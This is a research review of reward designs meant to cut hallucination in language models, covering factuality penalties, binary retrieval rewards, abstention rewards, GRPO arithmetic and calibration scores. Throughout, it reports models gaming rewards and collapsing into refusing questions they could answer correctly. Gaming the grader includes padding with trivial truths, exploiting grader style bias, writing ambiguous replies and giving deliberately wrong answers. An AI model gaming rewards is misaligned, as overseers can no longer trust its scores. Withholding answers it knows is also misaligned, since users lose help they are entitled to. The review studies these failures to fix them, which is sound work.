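In one medical model, rewarding detail raised the risk of hallucination in the first place. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) reports that the team trained this earlier model mainly with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points and became more likely to hallucinate.

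The obvious correction is to subtract the share of false claims from the rubric score. The team names two ways a model can game this penalty. In "redundancy-induced dilution", the model adds correct but low-value statements to lower the measured error rate. In "penalty-induced conservatism", it shortens its answers to avoid the penalty.

Against dilution, the team weights the claims. A program converts each claim and each sentence of the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a truth in ten different wordings counts only once. Each remaining claim gets a weight equal to its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. The penalty is then

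penalty = total weight of refuted or uncertain claims ÷ total weight of all claims

The team aims to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones. But the program weights claims by comparing them with the answer's own sentences, not with the patient's question. A trivial truth that has a sentence to itself closely resembles that sentence, so it should get a high weight, and twenty different trivial truths could still dilute the penalty. The method is better suited to stopping repetition than irrelevance, so stopping irrelevance depends largely on the rubrics. To improve the rubrics, the team searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects, drafts new criteria to penalize them and has human experts approve each criterion.

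Against conservatism, the team makes the penalty depend on how good the answer is otherwise:

reward = rubric score − g × penalty

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, and g rises with it, from 0.007 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. A poor answer therefore loses almost nothing for its false claims, so training first pushes the model to make its answers more useful. Only answers that already meet nearly all the criteria receive the full penalty.

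This arrangement can give a higher reward for a lower rubric score when an answer contains many errors. If the penalty is 0.3, an answer with a rubric score of 0.80 earns 0.78, while one with a rubric score of 0.95 earns 0.65. This happens only when the penalty exceeds 0.08. Average error rates in the team's experiments were about 8% or lower, so the problem should affect only unusually bad answers.

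On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the final model scored 65.1, compared with 66.2 for a version without the factuality reward. With the reward, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of uncertain claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations about as much but greatly lowered the HealthBench score. This is good evidence that the two changes together reduce conservatism. *Baichuan-M3* doesn't measure dilution separately, so the effect of the claim weights is unknown.

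### The case for all-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a "binary retrieval-augmented reward", which gives no partial credit. For each training prompt, the researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance. When the model produces an answer, a program selects the eight most relevant passages, and a grader, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. The answer earns 0 if the grader finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Under the grader's instructions, omitting information is not an error, and a claim passes if the passages neither support nor contradict it.

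They compared it with a continuous reward, factual precision measured by the VERISCORE method. The table shows the hallucination rate in long answers and the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a model judges answers to general requests.

| Model and reward | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, continuous | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
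| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, continuous | 46.9% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

Both rewards reduced the larger model's hallucinations by similar amounts, but the continuous reward lowered its AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than a point. The smaller model's score fell by only 3.3 points under the continuous reward.

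The paper's case studies illustrate weaknesses that the judges may have penalized. After training with the continuous reward, a model answered one request with general, superficial statements, while the model trained with the binary reward gave detailed, well-structured guidance. In another case, binary training removed errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added relevant examples of states named after royalty. These few selected examples can't establish how common each style was, but they are consistent with the AlpacaEval scores. The researchers also tried a general quality judge as the reward. It gave more weight to elaboration than to truth, and correcting a factual error in one answer raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training Qwen3-8B with this judge increased its hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%.

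Three modified rewards help to show where the protection comes from. In the first, the researchers made the VERISCORE result binary by passing any answer with at least half its claims supported, and the model still lost general quality. They attribute this to the grader's sensitivity to style, but the rule also lets a model dilute false claims with true ones. An answer with 8 true and 12 false claims fails, but adding five trivial truths brings it to 13 out of 25, and it passes. The second reward used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the model responded with correct but less relevant statements. The third replaced the binary verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, and the model exploited the grader's bias toward certain styles. A binary reward is therefore not enough, because a false claim must also fail the answer however many true ones accompany it.

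The comparison does not settle whether binary rewards are generally better than continuous ones, because the continuous reward, as the paper describes it, had no relevance term. Chen and colleagues saw the same kind of decline when they rewarded precision alone, and it disappeared when they added relevance. Both studies are thus evidence that rewarding precision alone encourages padding. A fair test would compare the binary reward with the continuous version that includes relevance, using the same model and data.

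### Why did one all-or-nothing reward shorten answers more than another?

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* claims that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking". Such a reward does resist padding, but models can still game it by leaving out detail, as they did under Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward.

The binary reward made answers shorter too. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model cut was false. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model alone can't explain the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results. Their experiments differ in at least three other ways.

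One is the KL anchor, which Wang and colleagues left out. With an anchor of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under a binary reward, all passing answers get the same multiplier, so training doesn't change how probable a long passing answer is relative to a short one. A continuous reward keeps favoring higher precision, with no passing mark at which the benefit stops. With β at 0.001, an answer whose precision is just 0.01 higher than another's becomes about 22,000 times more probable relative to it than before training, so padding that raises precision even slightly has a large effect.

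Even with the anchor, some pressure to shorten remains. Suppose the starting model writes the twenty-claim biography from the previous section seven times out of eight and the five-claim one the rest of the time. The long version passes 4% of the time and the short one 90%. About three quarters of the passing answers are then short, up from an eighth of the original answers. Real training stops well before reaching this mix, which is the theoretical optimum, and the anchor affects how far the model drifts on the way.

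In the researchers' test, a model trained with β at 0.001 gamed the binary reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In the main experiment, however, they used 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.001 for the 8B model, which kept its score, so a safe value for one model may not be safe for another. As a safeguard separate from the reward, they also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

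The standard of proof differs as well. Wang and colleagues' grader passed an answer only if the references supported every claim, but the binary reward only requires that the documents don't contradict any. Song and colleagues' annotators found 55% of claims supported and under 3% contradicted. At those rates, if claims were independent, a twenty-claim answer would pass the contradiction test at least 54% of the time and the support test about six times in a million. The binary reward therefore discourages detail far less. However, an invented fact earns full reward if no retrieved passage mentions the matter. The models don't seem to have relied on this much, because the graders in the final tests did require support and still found fewer hallucinations.

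The training data may matter too. The prompts used with the binary reward were real requests from chatbot users for which the researchers could find at least three web pages. Some of the questions Wang and colleagues used covered topics that one of their models only partly knew, so leaving out doubtful claims would have been an especially easy way to earn reward.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because the claim counts come from different tasks. Those for the binary reward come from biographies, where 71% of the starting model's claims were wrong, so it could cut many claims without losing any true ones. Wang and colleagues' models lost most of their supported claims on document questions and LongFact, where most claims had been right. On AlpacaEval, the binary reward shortened answers without lowering the win rate, even before adjusting for length, but the win rate measures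 a judge's overall preference, not how many facts were lost.

The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The evidence is most direct for the KL anchor, because weakening it was enough to bring back the short answers even under the binary reward.

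## Why can a model trained to admit ignorance refuse questions it can answer?

For short questions, a common reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Two research groups trained the same two models with this reward. In one study, the models abstained mostly on questions they would have got wrong, but in the other they also stopped answering many questions they could have got right.

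### A case where the reward worked

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this three-valued reward with GRPO to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions for testing models with access to retrieved documents. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward, which penalizes abstaining as much as an error. The table gives the rounded percentages of CRAG test questions that each model answered correctly, declined to answer or answered incorrectly.

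| Model and setting (right / abstained / wrong) | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 49 / 8 / 44 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 57 / 24 / 19 |
| Llama, without documents | 40 / 15 / 45 | 43 / 0 / 57 | 39 / 45 / 16 |
| Qwen, with documents | 49 / 13 / 38 | 54 / 1 / 45 | 50 / 32 / 17 |
| Qwen, without documents | 31 / 21 / 48 | 35 / 0 / 65 | 25 / 66 / 9 |

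The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward more than halved the share of wrong answers in every row. With documents, both models also gave more right answers than before training. Only Qwen without documents gave noticeably fewer right answers.

Wei and colleagues conclude that their models abstain only when they lack knowledge. Their evidence comes from a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. Their Llama model abstained on 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. But abstaining is the best response to almost every question in that set, so the result can't show whether the model also refuses questions it can answer.

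The table can be used to estimate roughly how many abstentions replaced a right answer. A model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answers everything, so its additional right answers indicate what the abstaining model gave up. For Llama with documents, the difference is 3.7 percentage points, and the abstaining model declined 24% of the questions. If both models do equally well on the questions they both answer, about 15% of the abstentions replaced a right answer. Across the table's four rows, the estimate ranges from 9% to 16%. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so on average these abstentions were sound.

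Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. As it rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, Llama's abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. They recommend 0 because it produced the best "truthfulness score", which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is also the average training reward when abstaining earns 0, so the comparison favours 0.

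### The same reward on different questions

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward, algorithm and models but trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries. Its results on that collection's test questions look quite different.

| Reward in training (right / abstained / wrong) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 6 / 55 | 23 / 33 / 45 |
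| Right-or-wrong | 56 / 0 / 44 | 37 / 0 / 63 |
| Three-valued | 35 / 54 / 12 | 12 / 83 / 5 |

Qwen lost half of its right answers and declined 83% of the questions. The check used above suggests that about 40% of Llama's abstentions and 30% of Qwen's replaced a right answer. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training, the figures are 47% and 52%, so Qwen must have declined some questions there that were above the 50% threshold. Training with the right-or-wrong reward also raised accuracy, so these figures include both answers the models gave before training and answers they could have learned to give.

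In one published example, the model trained with the three-valued reward was asked, "What type of database is library literature and information science?" It wrote that the database indexes and abstracts articles in the field, then said it didn't know the specific type. The correct answer was a bibliographic database, which the model had already described.

Llama did worse when each update used 64 questions, soon abstaining on all of them. All eight responses to each question then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". To find its cause, they sampled eight responses per question from the untrained models, grouped them by question and sorted the groups by outcome. Most of the groups that can change how often a model abstains contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

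### One GRPO group worked by hand

Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The abstention's advantage is 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65, which is exactly √7. With a penalty of 4, the average is −3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so the advantage is again √7. The group contains only two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. A milder penalty therefore doesn't weaken the push towards abstaining on such a question.

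On questions the model knows, training instead discourages abstaining. With seven right answers and one abstention, the abstention gets −2.65. By the formula, with a penalty of 1, a group discourages abstaining only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, though Wei and colleagues count every group with both an abstention and a right answer as discouraging it. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention still gets +0.90. Training therefore pushes a model that starts out wrong on most questions towards "I don't know" much more often than away from it.

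Once abstentions are common, the arithmetic also cancels out the designed penalty. Suppose that seven of the eight responses are abstentions and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. With a chance q of being right, its average advantage is (2q − 1) × √7, which is positive only when q is above 0.5. The answering threshold therefore moves to 0.5.

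This shift can cause errors in both directions. Under a penalty of 4, a model should decline a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, but the lone answer gets an average advantage of +1.06, so the update encourages it. Under a mild penalty of 0.25, the threshold should be 20%, so a question with a 40% chance is worth answering. The lone answer gets −0.53 on average, so the update discourages it. Developers who choose a mild penalty to keep a model answering can therefore get one that declines much more often.

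Che and colleagues prove this for any group size G, with √(G − 1) in place of √7. They also tested it by training only a small decision layer on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, the updates were the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Between 0.5 and a higher designed threshold, the updates discourage frequent answers and encourage rare ones. The model ends up answering such questions with a probability on the order of 1/G, so the number of samples per question affects how often a user gets a reply.

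The model learns nothing from groups with eight abstentions, so some training programs discard them and sample other groups instead. Che and colleagues prove that this can't prevent the collapse, because the average change to the model per sampled response stays the same. The program only uses more samples for each update.

### How refusal spreads to known questions

The arithmetic so far explains why a model learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che et al.) explains how the model can also start abstaining on questions it gets right, and why the KL anchor doesn't prevent this.

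They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). When v is 0, it answers half the time, and when v is −7, it answers about once in a thousand tries. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and if v could change separately for each question, training would push it by

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

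In the bracket, the expected score of answering, (1 + λ)q − λ, raises v when it is positive and lowers v when it is negative. The KL anchor, with strength β, pulls v back towards its value before training, v₀.

Both forces scale with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. If a question has a 90% chance of success and the penalty is 1, answering earns 0.8 points on average. The reward then pushes v up by 0.2 at the higher answer rate but only by 0.0008 at the lower one. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost none of the reward that would train it to answer more often. Che and colleagues call this weakening "saturation".

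The anchor's pull weakens as the model nears refusing everything, although developers usually expect it to strengthen the further a model drifts. The term inside the bracket does grow with distance, but p(1 − p) shrinks much faster, because the anchor averages over the responses the model actually samples, and nearly all of those are now refusals. This limits the anchor's total penalty for refusing everything. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, that penalty is about 2.1 × β, or 0.1 points per question at β = 0.05, the top of the usual range. If 30% of the model's answers were right, its old behaviour lost 0.35 points per question at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so refusing everything scores better even after the anchor's penalty is subtracted.

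Saturation alone does not cause a collapse. In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, three conditions must hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the answering threshold.
- The questions share a bounded readout. In other words, the model bases its decision on an internal signal with a limited range, and the same few parameters turn that signal into v for every question. Lowering v on hard questions then lowers it on easy ones too.
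- Abstaining is something the model can choose during training.

If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, as the scoring rule is designed to encourage. With a shared readout, the losses on hard questions first lower v for every question. The model can later recover by separating easy questions from hard ones more sharply, until v becomes positive again for the easy ones. But it has to learn this from a signal that has almost disappeared, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the sharpness required.

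The first condition can hold even at a low penalty. Che and colleagues cite 2025 results on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in many fields, where at least 33 of just over 36 public frontier models scored below zero at a penalty of 1.

Average reward, the usual record of a training run, hides the problem. In one simulation, half the questions have a 90% chance of success and half have 20%, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 points. Answering everything scores −1.48 points per question, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half would score about +0.23. A model that drifts into total refusal gains nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement in reward. Its average reward climbs steeply and then levels off, much as it does in a successful run, while the share of questions it answers falls to zero. To detect the difference, developers have to record that share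 as well, or make the model answer and check whether it can still do so correctly.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues ran both checks. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy. Each response had to begin with one of two words, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering from the model. They used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty can't explain the results.

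The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right and had not seen in training. In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and was below 0.00002 by update 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. This is withholding in the strict sense, because the model could still produce the correct answers but had stopped giving them.

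To find the cause, the researchers ran a control in which they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else, including the anchor and the random choices. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. The model therefore stopped answering easy questions because of what it learned from hard ones. In the collapsed model, the reward's push on the parameters was zero and the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the theory predicts. In the control model at the same point, the reward's push was 108.

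A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B began differently. When given the option to abstain, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its probability of answering still collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions. The recovery fits the theory, but many training runs would end before it happened. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their models for 140 steps.

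These tests covered only two models from one family and questions with short answers, and Che and colleagues built the training mixtures to meet the first condition. A fixed first word determined whether the model refused, so they did not test refusals in the model's own words. Their proofs don't cover ordinary language models, because these use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, so the evidence for such models comes only from the experiment.

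The trap that Gao and colleagues observed extends this evidence to a Llama model, ordinary GRPO and freely worded refusals. However, they did not force the collapsed model to answer, so they can't say how much of its knowledge was intact.

### Why didn't the first study end in collapse?

Che and colleagues discuss two successes with the three-valued reward, one by Wei and colleagues and a similar one by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *TIAR*. Both used a penalty of 1, which already sets the threshold at 0.5, so GRPO's shift to 0.5 changes nothing. Che and colleagues also suggest that curated questions or retrieved documents may have made answering score higher on average than abstaining, which would remove the first condition. They add that where the condition does hold, a rising average reward in a run of ordinary length is a sign of collapse, not evidence against it.

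The suggestion about the data is more convincing. The penalty of 1 can't explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues used it too. Starting accuracy does differ, in the direction the suggestion predicts. With documents, Llama began with 49% right and 44% wrong on CRAG, so answering earned slightly more than abstaining, whereas it began with 39% right and 55% wrong on NaturalQuestions.

A closer comparison comes from *TIAR*, which trained Llama with the three-valued reward on 656 CRAG questions as a baseline. It used 64 questions per update, eight samples per question, and the same learning rate and anchor strength as Gao and colleagues. This model kept answering, while the one trained on NaturalQuestions stopped. This suggests that the questions caused the difference, but not conclusively, because the CRAG run lasted only 20 updates and the other could have lasted up to 300.

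Qwen's result on CRAG without documents fits this explanation less neatly. Qwen got 31% of the questions right and 48% wrong before training, but afterward it still answered a third of them, most correctly. A model collapses into refusal only if answering everything loses points, but losing points doesn't make collapse certain. How well the model can already tell easy questions from hard ones should matter too. Wei and colleagues found that before training, Llama abstained less often when it was more confident, but a large share of its responses were wrong at every level of confidence.

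### Refusal comes before knowledge

Wang and colleagues, whose models lost so much detail in long answers, also trained them on short questions. A right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. On TriviaQA, the hallucination rate of MiMo-7B-RL-0530 dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to climb only after the hallucination rate had levelled off. By the end, in the version of training that graded only final answers, wrong answers had fallen from 61.5% to 26.9% and right answers had risen from 36.5% to 43.3%.

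This order makes sense because the model can avoid an error on any question by saying "I don't know", but has to learn or recall each fact separately. The early drop in hallucinations therefore comes mostly from the model answering fewer questions. On SimpleQA, the same training took Qwen3-4B from 2.7% right and 70.6% wrong to 0.7% right and 5.0% wrong.

If a refusal earns 0.1 points, a model should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 10%. Wang and colleagues trained their models with a modified GRPO. If it divided rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the threshold would have risen to 50% on questions the model had mostly stopped answering. This would make their models more cautious than intended, but they did not test for it.

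Wang and colleagues also found that a model can stop refusing entirely. In one experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer, and the other half did not. When the researchers left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to refuse only when the prompt mentioned refusing. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. That keeps the model able to refuse but doesn't show that it recognises what it doesn't know.

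A likely reason is that, without the instruction, a model may never write "I don't know" in training, so the reward for it has no effect. How often the model abstains at the start partly determines whether it ends up refusing every question or none.

### How much should abstaining earn?

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The researchers added "I don't know" to the four options for each question. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows this threshold alongside the results for two models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B.

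| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (right / abstained / wrong) | Qwen (right / abstained / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to size, since the larger one seems better at judging its own confidence. A more specific explanation is that a model collapses into abstaining only if answering everything would lose points. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. That is above the threshold in the first two rows and below it in the last two, and its abstention rate rises from 7% in the second row to 78% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above even the highest threshold, and it didn't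 collapse. Neither model abstained at −0.5, where the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly and abstaining therefore had no advantage.

Qwen's caution in the last row was useful. Compared with the untrained model, its right answers fell by 19.5 points and its wrong answers by 22. It would therefore have got slightly less than half of the declined questions right, well below the 65% threshold. Granite, in the same row, declined every question it could have answered correctly.

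The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by roughly ten points. Granite's abstentions rose by far more than that, but the fit with the theory is based on eight runs that weren't designed to test it.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training (0.03% of the time), and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining didn't change that. The model got 66% right and the rest wrong. The researchers then took the original model and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, this version declined 96% of the problems and got 2% right. With a reward of −0.5 it declined 44%, and with −0.95 only 5%. Once fine-tuning had taught the model to say "I don't know", the reward largely determined how often it did so.

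### Two repairs

*KARL* changes both the reward and the order of training. It samples eight responses to each question. If at least one is right, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. The method therefore makes a new estimate of what the model knows at every update. Wei and colleagues had earlier tried estimating this only once, by sampling 256 responses per question before training and rewarding abstention where none was right. This lowered their truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7, and they suspect that the estimates went out of date as the model learned.

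The new reward doesn't prevent excessive abstention on its own, because groups with only errors and abstentions still push the model towards abstaining. Gao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward. Errors and abstentions both earn 0 under this reward, so a group containing only those has no effect. The model learns to give more right answers, while the other half of the questions keeps it abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

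On NaturalQuestions, Llama then got 43% right, 17% wrong and abstained on 41%. Qwen got 26% right, 24% wrong and abstained on 50%. Both models answered more questions correctly than before training, which the three-valued reward had not achieved. The results depended on the mix of questions in the first stage. Without the right-or-wrong questions, Llama's accuracy fell to 36%. With only those questions, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore the behavior because there were no abstentions to reinforce.

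The repair's definition of knowledge encourages guessing. If the model answers every time, a question that it gets right on 10% of tries yields at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight. In those groups, abstaining earns the same reward as an error. This probably explains why the repaired models make more errors than those trained with the three-valued reward, 17% against 12% for Llama and 24% against 5% for Qwen. Measured by right answers minus wrong ones, KARL is ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four test sets. The exception is Qwen on NaturalQuestions, where KARL scores 2.1 and the model that declined 83% of the questions scores 6.8. A user who considers a false answer much worse than none might prefer the three-valued reward in more of these comparisons.

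Training data also limits the method. When Llama could already answer about 90% of the training questions, it barely learned to abstain and got 51% of the test questions wrong. When it could answer only about 10%, the two-stage method worked as well as it did with the standard set, even though that mix should favour a collapse into refusal.

Gao and colleagues had to change their grader too. When one language model classified responses as right, wrong or abstentions, the model in training began to write ambiguous replies. The grader could mark these as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not, so they avoided the penalty. The researchers now first search for phrases such as "I don't know" and send only the remaining responses to the language model grader.

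*TIAR* makes a smaller change. It keeps the three-valued reward and computes GRPO's advantages as usual, then adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of the group's answers, not counting abstentions, that are right. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, s is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65. With two right answers, one wrong answer and five abstentions, s is 2/3 and each abstention's advantage falls from −0.21 to −0.54. Pan and colleagues add the term after GRPO divides by the standard deviation because changing the reward itself weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions.

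This sharpens the contrast between easy and hard questions within a training run, but it doesn't remove the causes of collapse. On questions that the model always gets wrong, it strengthens the push towards abstaining, which carries over to easy questions. If all eight responses are abstentions, there are no attempts from which to calculate s, so the method changes nothing and a model that already abstains on every question will continue to do so.

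TIAR's measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, where reasoning models had abstained less than ordinary ones. They scored abstention with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Llama did better with TIAR than with the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR against 72.7% with the three-valued reward. Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but in their detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, TIAR has or shares the best score on two datasets for Llama and three for Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single run. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 of its full strength did worse than applying it fully or not at all, which suggests that chance affects the results considerably.

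Under both repairs, training still rewards or punishes abstention. Che and colleagues instead propose training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and deciding only afterwards which answers to show.

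## Is it better to train a stated confidence than to penalise wrong answers?

For short questions, training a stated confidence is probably better than penalising wrong answers. In most experiments, models trained to answer every question and state a confidence have kept nearly all their accuracy without gradually starting to refuse. The main weakness is that the stated confidence can reflect things other than the chance that the answer is right.

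Under this method, the model must answer every training question and add a number, such as 0.7, for its chance of being right. Once the model is in use, a program compares that number with a threshold and replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know". The same model could serve a quiz app that shows every answer above 0.5 and a pharmacy that shows only those above 0.95, whereas training with a fixed penalty aims at a single threshold. Because the model answers every question in training, it also keeps receiving feedback on its answers. The loss of that feedback is what made abstention collapse so hard to reverse.

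### The Brier score

Training this way requires a score for the stated number. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome Y, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, so the reward subtracts it from 1:

reward = 1 − (Y − c)²

If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the average reward works out as

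1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, c, and it is zero when c equals q. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, while 1 scores 0.80 and 0.5 scores 0.75. A scoring rule is called proper when stating the true probability gives the best average score.

The squaring is essential. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, stating 0.8 in this example would earn 0.68 on average and claiming certainty would earn 0.80. The model would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

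### Why the Brier score needs a reward for correctness

A model can also raise its Brier reward by changing its answers. When its stated confidence is below 0.5, a wrong answer earns more than a right one because it fits the low confidence better. At a confidence of 0.3, for example, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one earns 0.91.

Che and colleagues correct this by adding α points for a right answer. The table gives the average reward for a model that reports its accuracy honestly.

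| Accuracy | Brier reward alone (α = 0) | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With the Brier reward alone, a model that is right 30% of the time scores higher if its accuracy falls to 10%, and highest if it is always wrong and states zero confidence. If each right answer also earns 2 points, the same drop in accuracy lowers its score from 1.39 to 1.11.

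Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and Che and colleagues give different minimums for α because they ask different questions. Both results are correct. Damani and colleagues ask which behaviour earns the most, and prove that a weight of 1 is enough for the reward to keep rising with accuracy. Che and colleagues ask whether training always pushes the model in that direction, and require a weight above 1. At a stated confidence c, a right answer earns α − 1 + 2c more than a wrong one. With α at 1, a model that states 0.05 gains only 0.1 points by being right, and a model that states 0 gains nothing. With α at 2, the gains are 1.1 and 1. The lower weight should therefore work when the model already gets a fair share of the questions right, but it gives little incentive on questions it rarely gets right.

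A bonus for correctness does not stop every proper scoring rule from rewarding deliberately wrong answers. Damani and colleagues show that no fixed weight on the bonus is guaranteed to be large enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. At a weight of 1, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 scores better on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. They confirmed the problem with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with confidence 0. Under the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer on nearly every task and never predicted a draw correctly, while under the Brier reward with a correctness term it was right 34.4% of the time.

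The logarithmic version did not collapse on ordinary questions. It reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. One difference is that the toy task's prompt explicitly offered the invalid answer, so the model was sure to try it.

### Training a model to say how sure it is

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 0.1 loses 0.01, and a wrong one with 0.9 loses 0.81. The hallucination penalty therefore grows with the model's stated confidence.

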